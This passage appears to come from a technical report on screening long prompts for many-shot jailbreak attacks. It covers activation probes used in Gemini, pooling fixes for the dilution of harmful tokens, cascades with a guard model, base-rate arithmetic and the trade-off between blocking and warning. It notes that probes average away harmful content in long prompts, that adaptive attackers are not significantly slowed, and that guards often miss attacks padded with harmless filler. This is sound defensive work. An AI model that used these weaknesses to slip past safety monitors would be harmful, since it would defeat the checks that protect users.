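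The final system uses a probe to send about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, then combines the two scores. This works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. However, the experiments that compared designs limited exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so they did not test probes on very long prompts.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that length is a problem for probes too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and report that existing designs trained on short prompts did not generalize to long ones. When a probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones. If 50 harmful tokens score +4 each and 9,950 harmless ones score −1 each (invented numbers), the average is about −0.98, and the prompt looks harmless.

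Training on long prompts would help, but the team found that it raised the cost of training more than tenfold, so they redesigned the probe instead. One version takes the highest score of any token, which would be +4 in the example. Another computes weighted averages over overlapping windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest average, so a high score requires several suspicious tokens close together. This is similar to screening in overlapping pieces, except that the main model has already processed the whole prompt, so the windows add very little computation.

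The team also combined the probe with a language model. The system accepted the probe's score if it was very low or very high, and otherwise sent the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination missed fewer attacks than Flash alone and used Flash on less than 10% of prompts. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them, and they studied only prompts, not answers.

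### What to do with a flagged prompt

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false flags when attacks are rare. Suppose that a company receives 1,000,000 long prompts, of which 100 are many-shot attacks, and that its screen catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The screen flags 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless prompts, so only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are right. In general, if a share π of prompts are attacks, the screen catches a share r of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

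πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This problem is hard to see on *LongGuard*'s test sets because 58% of the texts in the main set are harmful. A change to the classifier can therefore raise F1 on these sets even if it would flag many more harmless prompts in real use.

A second classifier that reads only the flagged prompts helps a great deal. If it is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent, about 90 attacks and 100 harmless prompts remain flagged, so 47% of the flags are correct. The benefit shrinks if the two make the same mistakes, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a separate guard model.

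With a single screen, blocking every flagged prompt would turn away 9,999 honest users to stop 95 attacks. The company could instead add a warning to the flagged prompts and still send them to the model. Suppose the warning cuts the success rate of attacks from 60% to 2%, close to the rates in the test of the cautionary warning on Claude 2.0, and makes the model refuse 5% of the harmless prompts that receive it. Only about 500 honest users would then get a refusal.

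The comparison changes as the catch rate falls:

| Attacks caught | Flags that are right | Successful attacks if the company blocks | Successful attacks if it adds a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.94% | 3 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 0.70% | 18 | 19.4 |
| 25% | 0.25% | 45 | 45.5 |

The lower two catch rates are close to those of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and of the average guard model on the longest texts with harmless filler. At a 95% catch rate, blocking prevents about two more successful attacks than a warning but causes about 9,500 more wrong refusals. At 25%, the choice between them hardly affects the number of successful attacks, because nearly all of them come from prompts that the screen missed.

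Because a false flag does less harm when it leads only to a warning, the company can also lower the threshold. If the screen then caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless prompts, about 2.6 attacks would succeed and 5,000 honest users would get a refusal, both fewer than with blocking at the original threshold. A company may still prefer to block requests for help with weapons, since even one successful attack could do great harm.

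If the screen misses most long attacks, the company could add the warning to every long prompt. In the example, only 2 attacks would then succeed, whatever the catch rate, but the model would wrongly refuse about 50,000 harmless prompts. No published study seems to have compared these policies on real traffic, or measured the effect of adding a warning only to flagged prompts. The attacks that a guard model misses may also be ones that a warning is less likely to stop, so adding it to every long prompt may help less than it does in the example.
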